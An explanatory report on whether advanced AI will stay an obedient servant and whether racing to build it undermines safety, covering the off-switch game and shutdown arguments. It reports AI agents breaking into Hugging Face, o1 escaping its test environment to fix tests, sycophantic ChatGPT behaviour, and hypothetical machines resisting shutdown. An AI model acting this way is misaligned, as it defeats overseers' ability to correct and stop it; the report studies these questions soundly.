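# Will advanced AI be an obedient servant, and does the race to build it first undermine safety?

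## What are the two claims, and where do they come from?

Two claims shape much of the argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first, the "Jeeves view", is that an AI will remain a servant that does what its owners want, however capable it becomes. It is named after a valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic fiction. The second, the "race claim", is that whoever first builds an AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work gains a decisive advantage over everybody else, so developers race one another and spend too little on safety. Both names are shorthand for this report, and no established school of thought uses them.

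### The valet and the magazine article

Jeeves is the valet of Bertie Wooster, a rich and idle young Londoner who narrates most of the stories. Wodehouse wrote about the pair from 1915 until 1974, and "a Jeeves" has become an English expression for a perfect manservant. The joke is that Jeeves is much cleverer than Bertie. In *My Man Jeeves* (Wodehouse, 1919), Jeeves warns Bertie not to bet on a racehorse because its stable wants it to come second. Bertie backs it to win, loses, and appoints Jeeves "the brains of the establishment". He also wonders why Jeeves is content to press clothes, when he himself would try to be Prime Minister if he had half Jeeves's brain. People who doubt the Jeeves view similarly ask why a machine cleverer than its owners would be content to serve them.

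Later in the story, Bertie's friend Corky, a painter who lives on an allowance from a rich uncle, wants the uncle to approve of his fiancée, Muriel. Bertie asks Jeeves for a way to bring the uncle and Muriel together without the uncle learning that Corky already knows her. The uncle is a keen ornithologist, so Jeeves proposes that Muriel put her name to a children's book about birds, full of praise for the uncle's work. The uncle invites her to call, and some months later Bertie discovers that she has married him. Jeeves had foreseen the possibility. When Bertie complains that he might have warned them, Jeeves answers, "I hardly liked to take the liberty, sir." He has done exactly what Bertie asked, and Corky has lost his fiancée as a result. In other stories, even this model servant sometimes manages his master, quietly steering Bertie towards what Jeeves prefers.

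Both claims appear in *How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?*, Tad Friend's May 2018 article in The New Yorker. Friend described technologists weighing the risks of an "omnicompetent Jeeves". He also remarked that a first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, is cheaper to build than a first safe AGI, which favours the ruthless. This argument has two premises: safety work takes extra money and time, and the first developer to build AGI wins something the others cannot get later. If both are true, developers who skip safety work can build AGI sooner and beat careful ones to that advantage.

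### Earlier versions of both ideas

Neither idea was new in 2018. Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands* imagined machines whose prime directive was "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The machines do harm by following this directive. They interfere with every part of human life to keep people safe, and they lobotomise those who resist, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI.

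In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, accepted that people might keep thinking machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by cutting their electricity at critical moments, but he thought the experience would still humble humanity (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another piece from the same year, he was more pessimistic and expected the machines to take control at some stage.

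I. J. Good, a British statistician and early AI theorist, gave the servant idea its most quoted form. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

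In that sentence, Good states docility as a condition and does not predict that the machine will meet it. The condition is odd, because Good relied on the machine itself to explain how to control it, and people could trust that advice only if the machine were already fairly docile. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good's paper therefore contained both the hope of a docile machine and the sense of hurry more than fifty years before Friend's article.

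Good's hurry had nothing to do with beating a rival, though, and neither, for the most part, did that of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity had little choice but to rush towards intelligent machines, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive and a more capable civilisation would cope better. The competitors that the race claim requires appear in Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union compete to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes over the planet. A writer named Cade made the same case as a forecast. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Cade reasoned that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, and that this alone guaranteed somebody would build one. Cade also saw a dilemma for the builders, because restricting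 the information the machine received would make its decisions worse, while leaving it unrestricted would in effect hand the country over to the machine. This is an early version of the idea that caution reduces performance, on which Friend's remark also depends.

The best-known slogan for the race claim comes from Russian president Vladimir Putin. Speaking to students at the start of the Russian school year in September 2017, he said that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Associated Press, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'*, 2017). People usually repeat the line as a threat, but it was milder in context. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) notes that Putin also considered a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia, if it led, would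 share its know-how with the entire world. It is unclear how much weight that promise deserves. Putin was talking about power, and his remark doesn't support the further claim that a big prize makes developers careless.

### Terms

Most terms in this debate have technical meanings close to their everyday ones, but people use several of them loosely. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
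|---|---|---|
| Jeeves view | The expectation that a highly capable AI will remain an obedient servant of the people who own or use it | An investor assumes that a system able to run her whole firm will still do as she asks |
| Human-level AI (AGI) | An AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person | One system drafts contracts, repairs software and plans experiments to a professional standard |
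| Superintelligence | An AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work | A system outdoes the leading specialists in medicine, law and engineering alike |
| Obedience | Doing what the responsible people instruct and intend, including stopping or accepting correction | Halfway through rewriting a database, a system halts because its operator says so |
| Alignment | The match between what an AI system pursues and what the responsible people want it to pursue | A system with the job of cutting hospital waits shortens the waits and leaves the records honest |
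| Tool AI | An AI system that answers or carries out bounded tasks and leaves the choice of goals and actions to people | A program lists three routes and the driver picks one |
| Agent | An AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal | A system organising a conference books the hall, writes to speakers and pays the deposits |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses to | One state's AI could disable every other state's weapons |
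| Race dynamics | The pressure on each developer to go faster and take less care because rivals might arrive first | A company drops a month of testing because it expects a competitor's launch |
| Safety investment | The time, money, staff and computing power a developer spends on reducing the danger of its systems | A laboratory sets fifty researchers to look for dangerous behaviour before a release |
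| Common rule | A limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every competitor at once | A treaty obliges every developer to pass the same outside test |
| Unilateral restraint | Slowing down while rivals remain free to continue | One company holds back a model for six months while the others sell theirs |

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase. "Alignment" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because it leaves open whose wishes count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI and its risks, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI that faithfully helps its owner defraud customers is aligned with the owner but badly misaligned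 with everyone else. The Jeeves view doesn't rule out such an AI.

Tool AI is also easy to confuse with narrow AI, which does only one kind of task, such as playing chess. A system is a tool if people make the decisions. A chatbot that can discuss anything but only answers questions is therefore a tool, even though it isn't narrow.

### Understanding, following and stopping

The idea of AI as a perfect servant combines understanding an instruction, following it, and letting people stop the AI. An AI could do some of these without the others.

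Understanding what people mean is mostly a matter of ability. A system that can write a competent legal brief can probably also work out that "tidy up my inbox" does not mean "delete everything", and such mistakes should become rarer as systems improve. Whether the system acts on what it has understood depends on what it pursues, just as a con man can understand his victim's wishes very well without serving them. A model's grasp of what people mean is therefore welcome, but it is weak evidence about what the model will do.

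Following instructions is also difficult, because an instruction rarely includes everything the person wants. In the bird book example, Jeeves understood the request and carried it out. But the plan was meant to help Corky marry Muriel, and Jeeves said nothing when he saw how it might prevent the marriage. In the extreme case, Williamson's machines carry out the words "guard men from harm" more thoroughly than anyone wanted.

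Allowing people to intervene can even conflict with following instructions. Suppose a manager tells an agent to move a company's records to a new server by morning, and at midnight she tells it to halt. If the agent pursues only the original instruction, the halt order is an obstacle. Turing had treated the power switch as a possible safeguard, but by 1970 Good doubted that it would be enough. In his scenario, quoted by lukeprog, the machine recommends its own operators, suggests good pay for them, chooses older men who do not fear for their jobs, and later replaces them with robots so that nobody is left to switch it off. Each recommendation might look helpful to the people who accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the ability to adjust or halt a system's behaviour in its definition of control.

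Jeeves himself does not always obey. When Bertie orders a loud check suit, Jeeves objects twice and then gives way. In a later novel, Bertie refuses to give up playing the banjolele, and Jeeves resigns.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Either claim can be true while the other is false, because the Jeeves view is about how machines will behave towards their owners and the race claim is about rivalry among the people who build them.

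Either claim can be true while the other is false. If every advanced AI obeys, but five companies reach human level within a few weeks of one another, each gets its own Jeeves and none can dominate the rest. The Jeeves view is then true, but the race claim is false because arriving first brought no decisive advantage. The reverse happens if a government rushes, skimps on safety, and gets a system that obeys long enough to cripple every rival before it begins to resist correction. This second case requires the machine to obey for a while. If it never obeyed, the advantage would belong to the machine and not to its builder, a possibility that Meyer also raises in explaining the fears of Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Temporary obedience still contradicts the Jeeves view, which claims that AI will *remain* a servant.

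Both claims could be true, but they fit together awkwardly if AI is obedient without special effort. The first AGI would then be obedient even if its developer rushed, so it is less clear in what sense that developer had spent "too little" on safety. Developers would still have to guard against theft and misuse, since thieves could steal an obedient system and a customer could use one to help build a weapon. But Friend's remark about cost would be much less persuasive. It fits better with a weaker Jeeves view, on which AI stays obedient provided that developers do a fair amount of careful engineering, because a race could lead them to do less of that work.

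Both claims could also be false. Developers with no prospect of a decisive lead might agree on a common rule, take every precaution asked of them, and still build an AI system that does not let people stop it.

The race claim also has two parts: that the first developer could gain an overwhelming lead, and that competing for this lead makes developers neglect safety. A developer might gain such a lead without cutting corners, and companies might neglect safety to increase next quarter's sales rather than to dominate anyone. Evidence about the size of the prize therefore needs to be considered separately from evidence about developers' conduct.

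### The position in December 2026 and the questions it leaves

The strongest AI models now work as agents on scientific research, reason about physics and plan actions for robots. Several companies compete at this frontier. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a broad index of ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Whether such models count as human-level depends on the test. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tried six of them on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

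That leaves questions about both the servant and the race. Why would a system much more capable than its owners keep obeying them, and under what conditions would it let them overrule it? How reliably do current systems obey? Would the first developer of human-level AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, and does the hope of gaining one lead developers to invest less in safety? Even if the two claims are logically independent, does expecting an obedient machine make someone more willing to race to build it? And have any AI developers slowed down when under pressure from rivals?

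## Why might a very capable AI remain an obedient tool?

The most common argument that a very capable AI could remain an obedient tool is that ambition doesn't come from intelligence, so a machine need not have any. Other people argue from how engineers could design AI, what customers will buy, how training works, or how societies have handled earlier technologies. These arguments are mostly informal, and their conclusions differ. In some, AI would be harmless but not necessarily obedient, and in one it would disobey bad owners.

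### Intelligence without ambition

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He gave a longer version of the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he treats the goal itself as a separate matter. Human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because our brains are products of natural selection, a competitive process. An engineer designing a mind need not include that desire. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

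The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not produce an urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. If intelligence produced the urge, the sexes should not differ like this. The computer scientist Hector Levesque also thinks that people who fear intelligent machines are really picturing human psychology.

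The best reply accepts all of this. Nick Bostrom, whose work Pinker's side is usually answering, holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it is close to Pinker's premise. Pinker fairly infers that a clever machine need not want to rule us, but it is also fair to infer, as Bostrom does, that it need not want what we want. The danger Bostrom has in mind doesn't require ambition, because a system with almost any long-term goal will do better at it if it stays switched on and controls plenty of resources.

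Zador and LeCun add that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, and they cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. Williamson's fictional machines caused harm by following a directive much like this. Pinker thinks such scenarios refute themselves because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to grasp what a request means, when interpreting intentions is itself part of intelligence. That is a good answer to the fear that an AI would misunderstand us, but an AI could understand people well and still harm them.

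It is also not certain that machines lack a survival instinct just because they never evolved. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the Davos conference in January that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The article suggests that Harari's view of evolution may be skewed, and that people fear a machine's desire rather than its intelligence. But a weaker version of Harari's claim doesn't depend on evolution. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who scheme, bargain and cling to life. A model could learn to imitate that behavior and act on it, whether or not this counts as desire.

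LeCun didn't change his mind after July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing the attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that were supposed to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right that nothing like ambition was involved. But his explanation is an awkward defence of the Jeeves view, because presumably nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in at another company. If his description is accurate, the agents did something their owners didn't want while following their instructions, and only better sandboxes would have stopped them.

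### Tools and services

Others argue that developers could avoid the question of a machine's goals by building machines that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the dangers of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver then takes that route or asks for another. The program isn't trying to bring about any particular journey, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

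Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in one step. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He therefore expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

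Karnofsky also put the chance of disaster from building a vastly superhuman agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and adjust, whereas a tool lets people test as they go.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an economy of AI tools instead of a single one, which he called "comprehensive AI services". A translation system, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation and is then finished. It might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and might become far better than any human translator, but it would still only translate. Developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency push it to spend its computing power on the translation, which leaves little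 for anything else. Other services would design, test and upgrade the translator, so AI could speed up the improvement of AI without any one system rewriting itself. The collection of services would be generally intelligent without any single service having to be.

Drexler accepted that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. But he claimed that general-purpose agents would add little that services couldn't provide. He also saw only a weak incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI, since the stakes are high, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. He conceded that in markets and on battlefields, the need for fast reactions can justify the risk of giving up tactical control.

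The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which makes an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which implies that if a human reviewer takes up a fraction *h* of the time each decision needs, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed, however good its software becomes. At some point the reviewer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly winning because the human on the other side had made a mistake. People also often want a result rather than a tool, as when someone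 using Google Maps would rather just be at the destination.

The technical half of the argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Where taking actions helps, the agent will be better, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a problem, and which outside software to use.

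I find the economic half stronger.

The technical half of Gwern's argument shows that some agent could match any tool, but it doesn't show that developers can find that agent at the same cost, or that its extra ability is worth the extra danger. Much of a language model's ability also comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which is very tool-like training. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption of agents.

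A tool's own advice can also turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. Even when a person approves every step, the summary they see may leave out a drawback, as with Jeeves's scheme involving the bird book.

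Gwern has mostly turned out to be right on the economic question, as developers in 2026 sell their strongest models as agents. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a customer's files, write changes, run them and try again when something fails. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers build agents because users want them. Karnofsky had considered the objection that developers would build agents to outrun their rivals. He pictured this as a reckless programmer's choice, though agents are now ordinary products, and replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against such people.

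Part of his idea remains in these products. A user can have a coding agent ask permission before it runs a command, so a person again decides whether to act on what the software calculates. Users can also reduce or switch off these requests, and they always have a reason to, because it saves time.

All of this is consistent with the Jeeves view, since Jeeves is himself an agent. But it means developers can't take the easy route to safety, which is to build a tool that never starts anything and so never has to obey an order to stop. They need some other way to make sure an agent will stop when told to.

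### What customers will pay for

Commercial pressure might keep a very capable AI obedient. Software that ignores its instructions is defective, so its maker can expect to lose customers and pay for the damage. Pinker compares AI to other engineering, in which people test products before using them and keep adjusting them afterwards. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they "just call it 'building bridges.'" Drexler similarly treats human guidance as part of developing an application, because developers use it to find out what the client wants.

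Courts add to the pressure on companies to keep AI obedient. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The British Columbia tribunal took the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Any company with a chatbot now has a reason to want one that follows company policy. Forlini reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise placed responsibility on OpenAI's management.

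Russell is an awkward source to cite for this argument. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he mocked people who say we can just switch such machines off, as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that. Such a machine could plan to avoid being switched off, which is a problem bridge builders don't face.

The larger problem is that customers pay for results, and obedience is only one of the things that produce them. In Gwern's example, an investor wants "a money pump spitting cash" rather than excellent advice about stocks. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, meaning that they offer advice that people are likely to accept. Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, and it withdrew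 the update partly because users complained.

Penalties also come after the failure. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, and the firm soon lost its independence. Trading firms did not go back to human traders because, as Gwern notes, a high-frequency firm could not stay profitable with many people in the loop. Markets and courts are good at weeding out failures that people can see, trace to a company, and recover from. They offer much less protection against a system that behaves well until the stakes are high, or one that harms other people by obeying its owner.

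### Training and trying again

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more influence over an AI than anyone has over another person. Parents and employers can only reward, punish and persuade, while developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each number would affect the system's score on some measure of good performance. It then adjusts all the numbers to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Developers can also copy the system, test the copies in thousands of situations, and return to an earlier version if they dislike the results.

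LeCun makes a simpler version of this point. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports LeCun's October 2026 remarks in Seoul in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that developers can fine-tune language models, meaning train them further, so they don't give dangerous answers. He added that AI improves gradually and across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity.

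In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but argues that it is rational to expect gradual progress to solve the problem. He compares it to improving electric car batteries. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could build a 600-kilometre battery, but it was reasonable to plan on having one because battery designers only had to continue what they were already doing. Agar contrasts this with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, another unsolved problem, but one for which it would be silly to start building cages.

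Agar's reason is that agency comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines that form their own goals to be similarly clumsy, so that people will notice when the goals are bad. A cancer research system that decided to give people cancer would have to avoid suspicion, and a clumsy one would give itself away by recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its programmers would then correct it and try again. Agar thinks their job would be easier than that of a wayward teenager's parents, because parents can't reprogram their child. He also expects many AI systems to develop together and keep any hostile one in check.

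Agar also makes a fair logical point against Bostrom. Thought experiments in which a hostile superintelligence defeats every safeguard show that people could hardly stop such a machine once it existed, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

Training is hard to rely on because gradient descent acts on what developers measure. A system whose goal is to help can give the same answers in training as one that has only learned to look helpful, and the two then get the same score. Developers can't tell which they have built by inspecting the network's numbers, because they can't yet interpret most of them. Even Drexler, who is much more optimistic than Bostrom, says that deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so. A neural network also has no line of code that holds its goal, so programmers can't correct it by rewriting the "offending lines of code", as Agar imagined. They have to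 retrain it and check its behaviour again, and they can only retrain against failures they notice.

Training an AI to be more capable may also make it less docile. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A system is more useful if it learns to keep going when it meets obstacles, but some of those obstacles will be safeguards.

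Agar's battery comparison has a similar weakness. Battery research aims directly at longer range, but much AI research aims at greater ability, which could make control easier or harder. To support his expectation, Agar needs evidence that control is improving at least as fast as ability. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because people noticed it and OpenAI had the chance to try again, much as he predicted. But agents clumsy enough to be caught were already able to break into a real company, so the period in which bad behaviour is both obvious and harmless may be short.

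In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to have plenty of time to correct the machines at every stage. In 2018 he wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AGI. Several companies are now competing to build one. People may still manage to correct each generation of systems before the next arrives, but slow progress is no longer a good reason to expect that they will.

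Agar's hopeful ending also departs slightly from the Jeeves view. He wants developers to educate AI systems morally, and he expects a powerful, morally educated AI to refuse if a malevolent owner orders it to kill people. Most of us would want that refusal, but it means the machine sometimes puts its own moral judgement above its owner's instructions, so a lot depends on whether that judgement is good.

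### AI as a normal technology

The arguments so far try to explain why the machine itself would behave. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the people and organisations around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. A "normal" technology can still have enormous effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

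On this view, people don't need proof that an AI will always obey. They can limit what it can access, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and hold its operators responsible, as they do with other dangerous machinery. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, has a similar outlook. He told Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026) that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that he prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He complained that many of the young people at AI companies have never worked where engineers develop real products for real people "with discipline".

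Narayanan and Kapoor refined their position in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously but denies that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They see alignment as only one defence among several and want resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, to become central.

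This is closer to a plan for living with an unreliable servant than a promise that AI will be a good one. The plan's weak point is the quality of the institutions, and LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in is evidence against his own optimism. He told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the organisations closest to the most capable systems are currently bad at one of the ordinary precautions that normal technology requires. Calling the risks "science fiction" isn't very reassuring either. Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

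Societies may also have more time than in the most dramatic forecasts, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't protect anyone from what happens inside the company that builds a system, which has the newest models first.

### Should AI be a servant?

People sometimes cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) in support of the Jeeves view, but her claim is about how people should build and treat robots, not how robots will behave. Bryson argues that people remain responsible for robots because they design, build and own them, and that treating a robot as a person misplaces that responsibility and diverts care from actual people. By "slave" she means a servant that somebody owns, and she recommends that builders not make robots to which we would owe anything.

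Bryson argues that people should build robots to be servants, which doesn't mean that they will. There would be little point in urging this if robots were bound to be servants anyway. Someone could agree with her completely and still expect developers to fail, through carelessness or because nobody knows how to succeed. Someone else might expect AI to be perfectly obedient and be horrified, either because the machines might deserve better or because, as Agar's example suggests, they would also obey a murderer.

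The mathematician Norbert Wiener doubted in 1960 that the recommendation could be carried out in full. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Gwern uses the passage to introduce the economic case for agents. Wiener's remark is too brief to prove anything, but the trade-off it describes is real. The more an owner relies on a servant's judgement, the less the owner can specify in advance or check afterwards.

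### Which arguments would survive much greater ability?

LeCun's remark in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity applies only to current AI. The hope of repeated correction also covers somewhat more capable systems, but only while people can notice a system's failures and recover from them. The market argument has the same limit, since nobody can sue or change supplier once a system has made itself impossible to correct. Narayanan's "unless and until" makes the normal technology view explicitly conditional, although better security and a more resilient society would be worth having however capable AI becomes.

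The separation of intelligence from goals would hold for a superintelligence as well as for a chess program, but it doesn't determine what the goals will be. Drexler's example of a translator gives more reason to expect an obedient tool, because a system that only translates can become much better at translating without becoming harder to control. However, customers also want agents, and companies are already selling them.

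The argument from training partly holds for a far more capable AI. Developers will still be able to adjust every number in its network, but they will find it harder to tell whether the adjustments have worked once its output is too difficult for them to check and it can recognise when they are testing it. Its obedience would then depend on whether it had a reason to accept correction from people who understand less than it does.

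## When would a rational machine let its owner overrule it?

A rational machine whose only goal is to serve its owner will let the owner overrule it as long as it expects the owner's judgement to be better than its own. That makes obedience hard to keep, because people build more capable machines largely to get better judgement than their own. Several researchers have worked out the mathematics of this conflict, and some have looked for designs in which obedience doesn't depend on whose judgement is better.

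### Wiener's clever slave

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, illustrated the conflict between subservience and intelligence with a Greek philosopher who was the slave of a less intelligent Roman. Wiener supposed that such a slave must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

Wiener also doubted that an off switch would be enough, even for a machine that didn't resist being turned off. To stop a machine in time, people have to know that something is going wrong, and a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsalable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The draughts programs of the time could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20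 hours of learning, so Wiener thought designers were losing track of their machines' tactics too.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Wiener's factory owner presses the switch too late. A later argument is about machines that would try to stop him from pressing it. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro pointed out that self-preservation helps with almost any task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this argument. A robot can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so even a robot indifferent to its own existence has a reason to keep itself running. Aims that are useful for achieving other aims are called instrumental goals. In his 2012 version of the argument, Nick Bostrom called some of them "convergent", meaning that they improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

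This argument assumes that the machine knows people can switch it off, is able to interfere, and cares about something that would happen after the shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the counterexample of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero presumably doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so its goals make no difference to whether people can shut it down. Drexler's translator barely meets the third condition, because its task ends once it has produced its text.

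Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals, and staying switched on may help with one and damage another. If the agent also values respecting people's wishes, defying a request to stop would work against that goal, which the coffee example leaves out. The argument is also meant to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but a catastrophe would itself ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad is right that even if self-preservation helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would fight their owners at the risk of catastrophe. But developers still have to give the agent the goal of respecting people's wishes, and know that they have succeeded.

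Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose result Thorstad discusses, have tried to turn the claim about "most goals" into a theorem. They assume that training determines what an agent does in situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with that training is equally likely. Whenever a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown a bad choice, provided the agent cares enough about the future. If there are many such states, only a small share of the possible sets of rewards favour shutdown.

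The weak point is the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you know about theft, so you leave the snake alone. The many bad things you could do with it hardly matter. AI models generalise from experience too, if less reliably. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most variations of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. So the theorems don't show that AI will probably resist shutdown, though the coffee example is still a good reason not to assume it will be docile.

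### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what a robot would do if its only goal were to benefit a particular person and it was unsure what would benefit her. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose she always knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives. If the action would help her, she allows it, and the robot does what it would have done anyway. If the action would harm her, she stops it, which also serves the robot's objective. This holds even if the robot is nearly certain that the action is good. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks. A lightning strike that cut the power would provide no such information, so the robot would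 have good reason to guard against one.

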